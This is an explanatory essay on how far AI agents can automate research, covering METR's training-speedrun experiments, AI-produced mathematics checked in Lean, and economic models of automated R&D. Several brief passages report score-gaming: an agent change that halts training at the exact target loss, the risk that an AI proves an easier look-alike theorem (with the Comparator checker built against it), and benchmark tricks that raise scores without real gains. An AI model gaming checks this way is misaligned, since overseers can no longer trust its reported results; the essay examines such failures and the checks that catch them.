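METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to about $10,000 over five days. It had 32 H100 chips for experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was only noise. A program's running time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tests many versions will find some that look faster by luck. When METR reran each apparently improved solution more than 40 times, these two models' gains disappeared, so their expenditure horizon is zero.

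The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, or about three working days.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to merge into the shared code. The maintainer accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, which works for little besides this exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by measuring how long each part of a training step took. But the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", and the maintainer thought such changes would be less useful for other models.

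After about $10,000 of spending, Opus 4.8 had made training roughly 1.5 percent faster. If 60 percent of that is fit to merge, the useful gain is 0.9 percent, which people would have delivered for about $2,250. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's useful gain would have cost about $1,250 to get from people. Stopping the runs earlier would have been better value, because much of the spending near the end produced very little improvement.

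The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR gives several other reasons for caution. Its agents probably ran more experiments than they needed. The starting code already included improvements by other agents, which may have left fewer for these agents to find. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, the results are weaker evidence about other problems.

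An agent can also seem to discover an improvement that it actually remembers. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied improvements it remembered from later records, so METR did not count those runs. METR found no sign that any of the models knew the records set after March 2026.

### The apple-picking model

Ten runs of an agent that can do three days of human work might not produce thirty days' worth. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why by comparing research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can only reach the lower branches.

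Let h be the share of all possible improvements that the agent can find. People can find every improvement, but they search more slowly. If x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on agents and people, and k_A and k_H are the rates at which they find improvements, the share that nobody has found yet is

h · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

Agents and people both reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second.

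Suppose h = 0.6, the agent's rate is 1 and the human rate is 0.2. After spending x, an agent working alone finds a fraction 0.6 · (1 − e^(−x)) of the improvements, and people working alone find a fraction 1 − e^(−0.2x). The last column gives the amount people would have to spend to find as many improvements as the agent did.

| Units spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Human spending that matches the agents |
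|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 52% | 33% | 3.7 |
| 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 4.6 |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about 4.5 units, beyond which people stay ahead. No amount of spending on the agent can replace more than about 4.6 units of human work.

The table also shows that two agents can be worth less than two people. One unit of spending on agents does as much work as a person who costs 2.4 units. Two such people would cost 4.8 units, but two units of spending on agents replace only 3.7 units of spending on people. The second agent looks for the same easy improvements as the first, and fewer of those remain. A second person adds more, because people can also find improvements that agents miss.

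The best plan is to use both. A buyer should pay for the agent until its next improvement costs as much as a person's. With these numbers, that happens when

0.6 · e^(−x) = 0.2 · (0.6 · e^(−x) + 0.4)

which gives e^x = 6 and x ≈ 1.8. By then the agent has found half of all the improvements, for which people would have needed 3.5 units. If the buyer has 4.5 units and spends the other 2.7 on people, they find 71 percent in total, compared with 59 percent if the buyer uses only agents or only people.

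In this model, agents give research a one-off boost. People then continue at the same rate as before, finding 18 percent of the remaining improvements with each unit of spending. Estimating r, the returns to research, from human work would overstate what additional copies of an agent can achieve, because the agent's returns fall as it uses up the improvements within its reach.

A better agent can find improvements that the old one could not. Suppose a new model raises h from 0.6 to 0.8 when half of the improvements are still left. The old agent could have found only 10 of those 50 percentage points, but the new one can find 30. For one unit of spending, the new agent then finds 19 points, while a person would find 9. Progress would jump with each new model, though Cunningham and Shetty expect it to look smoother in practice because releases are frequent and people keep improving the programs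 that run the models.

### Where the model may fail

In the model, the stock of improvements is fixed, but human discoveries can add new ones. One of GPT-5.5's small gains on the speedrun came partly from changing when a Muon setting winds down. No agent could have found that change before someone invented Muon. If deep human ideas regularly create such easy work, agents will keep finding improvements to make even if they never have a deep idea.

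It also assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate. If they tend to find the easy ones first, agents will find little left to improve in a program that experts have worked on for years. That could partly explain why METR's agents gained so little on the speedrun.

People and agents may also do better as a team than the model allows for, for example if a person chooses the direction and an agent does the tuning. METR did not test such teams, but it cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which people did worse with AI than without it.

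The limit on what an agent can find may be less sharp than h implies. In the model, an agent that has found nearly everything within its reach gains almost nothing from further spending. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 instead gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars, so their returns diminished strongly but did not level off.

We also can't measure h before running the agent, and people disagree about how much work current agents can contribute. In the same essay, Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional labour, and in another place around a month. METR's later runs, on one problem that had been searched unusually well, suggest about three days at most.

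### Newer models on a second speedrun

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the newest models could change the results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) included several of them among the 18 models it tested in 153 runs. It used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and where contestants mainly improve the optimiser. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The latest human record claim was 2,600 steps.

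| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Differences between models ranked next to each other mean little, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, and two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day. But Fable 5 is far ahead of GPT-5.5. It had closed 41 percent of the gap after one day and took nearly eight more days to double that.

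This fits the prediction that better models find improvements that older ones miss. But the agents were catching up with people, which is easier than beating the record because a program that is far behind has more gains left to find. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ideas resembled ones already in the literature. Prime Intellect did not estimate what people would have charged for the same progress, so we can't calculate an expenditure horizon.

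Almost all the models found the same winning ideas. The better models differed mainly in running better experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after one bad result, sometimes one caused by a bug in their own code. The best models repeated tests with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study of open research questions did not test their ideas this carefully.

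A laboratory could therefore save money by letting the most careful agent test for longer instead of running many models side by side.

Other tests gave less impressive results. In a benchmark by Intology, cited by Prime Intellect, agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100 chips and recovered less than a tenth of what people had achieved in five months.

### Searches with an automatic score

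In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an agent on nanochat, his own program for training small language models. The agent changed the code, trained a model for about five minutes, kept the change if the loss fell, and tried again. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept reduced the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent.

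About 97 percent of the attempts failed, and each successful change contributed only about half a percent. That was acceptable because a failed attempt took a few minutes on one chip and no human time. If a person had needed an hour to judge each attempt, the checking alone would have taken 700 hours.

Karpathy said the gains were real and he had missed them when tuning the program by hand, though he did not call them groundbreaking. The agent had mostly adjusted settings. It also changed the random seed, which only sets the random choices in a training run, so the gain from that change was probably luck.

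Anthropic has used similar agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in other models. Claude found methods that improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable.

On deception, Claude's method closed 85 percent of what Anthropic measures as the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, Claude's method would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers would have raised it to 68.

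Agents that can test their work against a benchmark thousands of times may find tricks that raise the score without improving the model. Anthropic therefore checked the methods on benchmarks Claude had not seen, and with a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The best methods passed both checks and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones Claude had used, which makes them more useful than a setting that helps only one small model.

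In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance that a model normally loses under weak supervision. They took five days and cost $18,000. Human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven days. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

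These are larger wins than any agent has had on the speedrun. But the studies compare agents and people after about a week of work, and the apple-picking model predicts that agents do best early on. With a few months and the same computing power, people might have caught up. Both studies come from the company that sells the agents, and both used problems with an automatic score, which much alignment research lacks.

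### Work done by AI and the speed of progress

AI companies often report how much of their work AI does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the best-known example. Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have therefore made each researcher at Anthropic more than twice as productive. In a survey Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, employees estimated that the gain was about four times. In a separate survey, METR's own staff estimated about two times. METR urges caution about both surveys, since people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

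AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much because the other steps still take time, as they do in software releases. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code.

The same happens when AI speeds up one part of a program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, made an important calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. This cut total training time by 1 percent, which suggests that the calculation had taken up only about 5 percent of that time.

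METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for an effect in seven long-running public records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for the chess program Stockfish, software for solving planning problems, an image recognition contest and the speedrun. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of those gains have been credited to AI.

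Agents did set some records. Hiverge's system cut the best time in the image-recognition contest by about 23 percent, and by August people had credited AI in five speedrun records. But people had made similar gains before, so these records did not change the trend. METR finds the unchanged trend puzzling, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at little cost.

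METR suggests several explanations. AI companies may keep their best improvements secret, which seems plausible for training methods that give them an advantage. People may have spent too little on running agents on these problems, or the problems may be unusually hard for AI. Progress on the speedrun has been steadier since September 2025, and some contributors may have used AI without mentioning it.

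The search for security flaws in software has accelerated sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Searchers can often prove that a flaw is real by making the program fail, and each flaw needs its own repair, so finding another is useful even after many others.

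In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 percent. Attackers may need more time, since they often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. METR also found that the most severe categories grew more slowly than the rest, so the additional flaws may matter less on average.

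## AI-produced mathematics: many results that can be checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, with claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments, and if someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check whether it is valid. So if slow experiments and unreliable checks are what keep more research from producing more useful results, AI should do especially well in mathematics.

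### What a formal check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem as a precise statement and its proof as code, usually building on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

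An AI could still try to cheat, for example by proving an easier theorem that looks like the right one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a checker, Comparator, that guards against this. It requires the submitted statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy. It also rejects proofs that assume the result as an extra axiom, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

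Checking a proof does not show that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Problem 741 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the density of a set of numbers, and density has several definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. Both proofs can be valid without settling which definition Erdős had in mind.

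A valid Lean proof can also differ from the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. Because of the mismatch, however, the code doesn't verify the argument in the paper, which is the one people are trying to read. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

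Formal proofs can be extremely long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. AI can now do much of the work of translating proofs into Lean. Scientific American reports that a system from the company Math, Inc. turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of code on its own. The company says it can't yet do this in many areas of mathematics, because Lean lacks the building blocks.

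### Erdős problems solved with AI

The mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist from the chip study) runs a website that lists the problems Erdős posed, some famous and some that hardly anyone ever tried. In December 2025, *Formalization of Erdős problems* counted more than 1,100, about 40 percent of them solved. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217, with 565 solved. That is over a hundred more solutions, but some of them came from human work or from old proofs that people had overlooked.

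In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it doesn't add to what mathematicians have proved.

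AI systems have since produced new proofs, though many were for obscure problems that needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom name three exceptions, all famous problems with many earlier papers on them. One was the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. They also describe a broader search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine.

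### Eleven times the spending

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose 68, each of which would earn a human solver a paper in a leading journal. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

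Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent programs. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

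Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced 2.5 times as many solutions, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. The three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each.

However, the $20,000 figure understates what Epoch spent. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used those of an older model. Each failed attempt actually cost about $550, which brings the first run to about $37,000. That run also solved problem 1, which Epoch left out of the score because the solution cost more than $300. On these figures, six times the spending gave 1.7 times the solutions, a λ of about 0.3.

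Neither value is reliable. With two successes in 68 attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 percent. Epoch also changed the budgets, the agent programs and the number of attempts at the same time, so we can't tell whether Astra needed more attempts or longer ones. Some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again. An agent may also have found a correct argument but used up its budget while translating it into Lean.

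Astra made three attempts at each of the 56 problems in the last row of the table and solved none, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 2 percent. If each problem had been like 548 and 571, with about a one-in-three chance per attempt, Astra would have solved nearly 40 of them. The average attempt cost about $1,100, so even with a 1 percent chance each solution would cost around $110,000. A few problems were easy for Astra, but it had little chance of solving the rest at these budgets.

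This is close to the apple-picking model, in which an agent soon exhausts what it can reach. The mathematician Terence Tao has described the same pattern with Erdős problems, where agents solve the easiest ones and then stall until the next model arrives. The next model seemed to help here. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's October release. But OpenAI did not run its model under Epoch's rules and has not published a full list of the problems it tried.

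### How good are OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the groups and special cases for another 27 percent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published group. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times), OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so this fraction isn't quite a success rate.

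The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each published group cost $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

Tao has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI did disclose the approximate number of problems this time. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Mathematicians could then see what kinds of problem the model fails at.

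One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who says nobody imagined such a result without a proof of the full hypothesis. The result comes with a Lean proof. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake about what was proved. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the average result.

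Another result would settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole proof would have a 73 percent chance.

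This kind of dependence had already caused trouble. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one undermined the other two, which relied on it. It revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. In late November, Infobae still mentioned only three withdrawals. That could mean the manuscripts are mostly right, or that few people have read them closely.

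Only about 42 percent of the main results have a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 groups for people to check by reading. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who had an idea first. After OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the October manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

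### How long does it take people to read them?

No one has published a count of the manuscripts that experts have read. If reading one carefully takes two weeks, a single mathematician would need nearly 28 years without holidays to read all 722. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but each would have to put other research aside.

The Navier–Stokes paper gives a real example of how long people can take to understand an AI-produced result. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find its solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

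Poor writing slows this down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to provide better explanations and citations in future releases.

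On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. The result has a Lean proof, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts examining it. They say their involvement does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Another is a 1,147-page proof about the theory behind particle physics. OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists judge whether it is correct.

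Secrecy can also waste human effort. In September OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but didn't say which ones. A mathematician who had spent years on a problem couldn't know whether to continue. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result because of rumours that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in their field. OpenAI's release did include a claimed proof of the conjecture.

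### What is left when checking is cheap

Formal checking removes false positives. In the earlier example of 10,000 results, a test that passed 5 percent of the bad ones left nearly 600 for people to examine. Lean would leave only the 100 good ones, as long as each had a formal proof and the right formal statement. An AI can also run the check while it works and, without taking up anyone's time, try again until a proof passes.

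Somebody still has to choose the problems. Epoch's experiment used questions that Erdős had asked and Bloom had selected. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. AI may be starting to do some of this too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the model can produce questions as easily as proofs, mathematicians will have to decide which answers are worth reading.

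The disproof of problem 1 shows what people can add after a proof has been checked. No two different selections from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8 have the same sum. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be. Doubling each time gives 2^(n−1), and he conjectured that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Astra used a sequence of matrices to prove that the improvement can be as large as you like. When Bloom tried to understand the proof, he rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. Lean had already accepted the proof, so his version didn't make it any more correct, but it may make the idea easier to use elsewhere.

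In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 groups, they would find many uses for them, some practical. He acknowledges that people could leave the understanding to AI too, but he would rather humans kept doing it. If AI systems can build on proofs that no person has read, slow human reading will limit mathematics less.

Importance is the hardest to judge quickly, since Lean accepts trivial theorems as readily as great ones. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that even a good theorem may not be the most valuable part of a paper. He says the real innovation in one of his own papers was a pair of definitions, which other mathematicians later used in a 700-page book. For OpenAI's results, the best early sign of importance is whether others build on them. The zeta result led to at least one follow-up paper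 within days, but it will take years to see how many of the other 371 groups lead to further work.

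## What economic models predict if research labour is automated

In every case so far, machines took over some steps of research and left the rest to people or slow physical processes. Economists have modelled what would happen if machines did more or all of these steps. Their predictions range from a modest one-off gain to progress that keeps speeding up by itself, and much of the difference comes from assumptions that nobody has tested well.

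### How much the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing code. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones.) Total research effort is a kind of average of the work done on each task:

effort = (average of x^θ)^(1/θ)

Here x is the amount of work done on one task, and θ measures how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. When θ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so excellent data analysis can make up for a poor question. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks count. Suppose there are two tasks, each with x = 1. If x rises without limit for one of them, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the average with θ = −1 never exceeds 2.

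With θ = −1, the model works like a project whose steps are done one after another, so their times add up. Suppose a project takes 12 months, 4 for the machines' tasks and 8 for the people's, and the laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines. If the machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, their 4 months disappear. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend money on them, so it can pay for 50 percent more people, who finish the remaining 8 months of work in about 5.3 months. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast as before, and better machines can't make it any faster.

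AI may also take over some of the people's tasks. If people keep a share ρ of them, their work takes a fraction 2ρ/3 of the original 12 months. It also used to get a fraction 2ρ/3 of the budget and now gets all of it, which speeds it up by the same factor again. The ceiling on how much faster progress can get is therefore

(2ρ/3)^(−2)

If AI takes over 25 percent of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. At 90 percent, the ceiling is 225, and the 12-month project takes less than two days. For other values of θ, the exponent −2 becomes 1/θ − 1. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on θ.

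| Human tasks taken over by AI | Ceiling, θ = −0.5 | Ceiling, θ = −1 | Ceiling, θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

The ceiling of 225 depends on the assumption that adding people doesn't make each person less productive. The laboratory now spends its whole budget on tasks that used to get a fifteenth of it. In the model, fifteen times as many people work on them, so the tasks get done fifteen times as fast. If the additional people contributed nothing, the ceiling would be 15.

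AI also can't replace all of a laboratory's equipment. The third of research spending that doesn't go on wages pays for microscopes, telescopes and buildings as well as computers. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, progress becomes (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44, times as fast. Taking over more tasks without getting better at them also has a limited effect. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, and then take over the other half at the same cost, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

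The main evidence that θ is near −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They estimated θ in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But they studied how results depend on the people who do the research, not on the machines. A weak co-author can spoil a paper in ways that a slow computer can't, so θ could be different when AI replaces some of the work.

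Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that θ is well below 1. But it doesn't distinguish a θ of −0.5 from a θ of −2, and the table's results for those two values differ almost sixtyfold when AI does 90 percent of human tasks.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more favourable formula, in which effort is proportional to cognitive labour to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3. This is the case θ = 0, where effort has no ceiling. With the same physical inputs, a thousand times the cognitive labour would give about 126 times the effort, compared with 3.3 times for θ = −1 and the same starting shares.

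The ceilings probably differ between fields. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics. The ceilings also cover only the first effect of better AI. If problems get harder as a field advances, part of the gain in growth will fade, as it did for the laboratory that hired ninety recruits.

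### Would a thousand copies do a thousand times the work?

Once an AI system can do a good researcher's whole job, a company could run a thousand copies of it. If the duplication parameter λ is 0.75, the copies would make progress about 178 times as fast as one copy, and if λ is 0.5, about 32 times as fast.

Estimates of λ from human researchers don't establish which value applies to AI copies, because the estimates can reflect less able recruits as well as repeated work. AI copies are all equally able, and they could read different papers and specialise in different problems.

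But they may repeat one another more than people do. A team of one person's copies would share that person's blind spots, and nobody would object to a mistake they all find natural. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects extra agents to help little once there are many, because similar models keep proposing similar solutions. Tang and Yang's finding that AI research agents produce a narrow range of ideas gives this some support. Lambert also doubts that people could direct so many agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. That limit would go away if agents could choose good tasks, though he expects them to run into the same problem.

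A thousand copies of a mediocre AI researcher also may not match one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

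### More copies, faster copies and better judgement

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour, while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

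If we treat the whole shortfall as duplication, these guesses imply a λ between 0.1 and 0.44. Most of the researchers instead attributed the shortfall to the time and computing power that experiments take. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments. All five were very uncertain. Forethought found them through personal contacts and thinks they expected faster progress than most AI researchers did. They also answered before agents could do much research, so the range is only a rough guide.

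One copy that thinks thirty times as fast could speed up research more than thirty copies at normal speed. With λ = 0.5, thirty copies working in parallel make progress about 5.5 times as fast as one. A single copy that thinks thirty times as fast does thirty years of work in a year and can use each result before it chooses the next question, so it could make progress thirty times as fast, but only if experiments speed up too. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking thirty times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast.

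Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, helps most when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month but its staff can prepare only 50, and one experiment in 25 leads to an improvement. The laboratory then gets two improvements a month. If copies of an AI researcher give it 900 times the labour, it can run all 100 experiments and get four improvements, but more copies or faster ones add nothing further. If the copies also choose experiments twice as well, it gets eight. If they can also learn as much from experiments a fifth of the size, the chips can run five times as many and the laboratory gets 40 improvements a month, 20 times the original number.

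The interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. Some thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a researcher with better judgement could pick out more of the valuable ones. Small experiments have limits because some methods work only on large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which worked on GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

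AI judgement seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of decisions by people and by Claude in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The comparison covers only the choice between possible next steps, which is one part of research taste, and it comes from the company that sells the model.

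### Can labour replace computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more of it per employee. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour can largely replace computing power if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits progress however much there is of the other.

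Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58. If labour and computing power start with equal shares of spending, a thousandfold increase in labour would then increase research effort about 330 times without more chips. In a second version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a thousandfold increase in labour would add nothing once the available experiments ran out.

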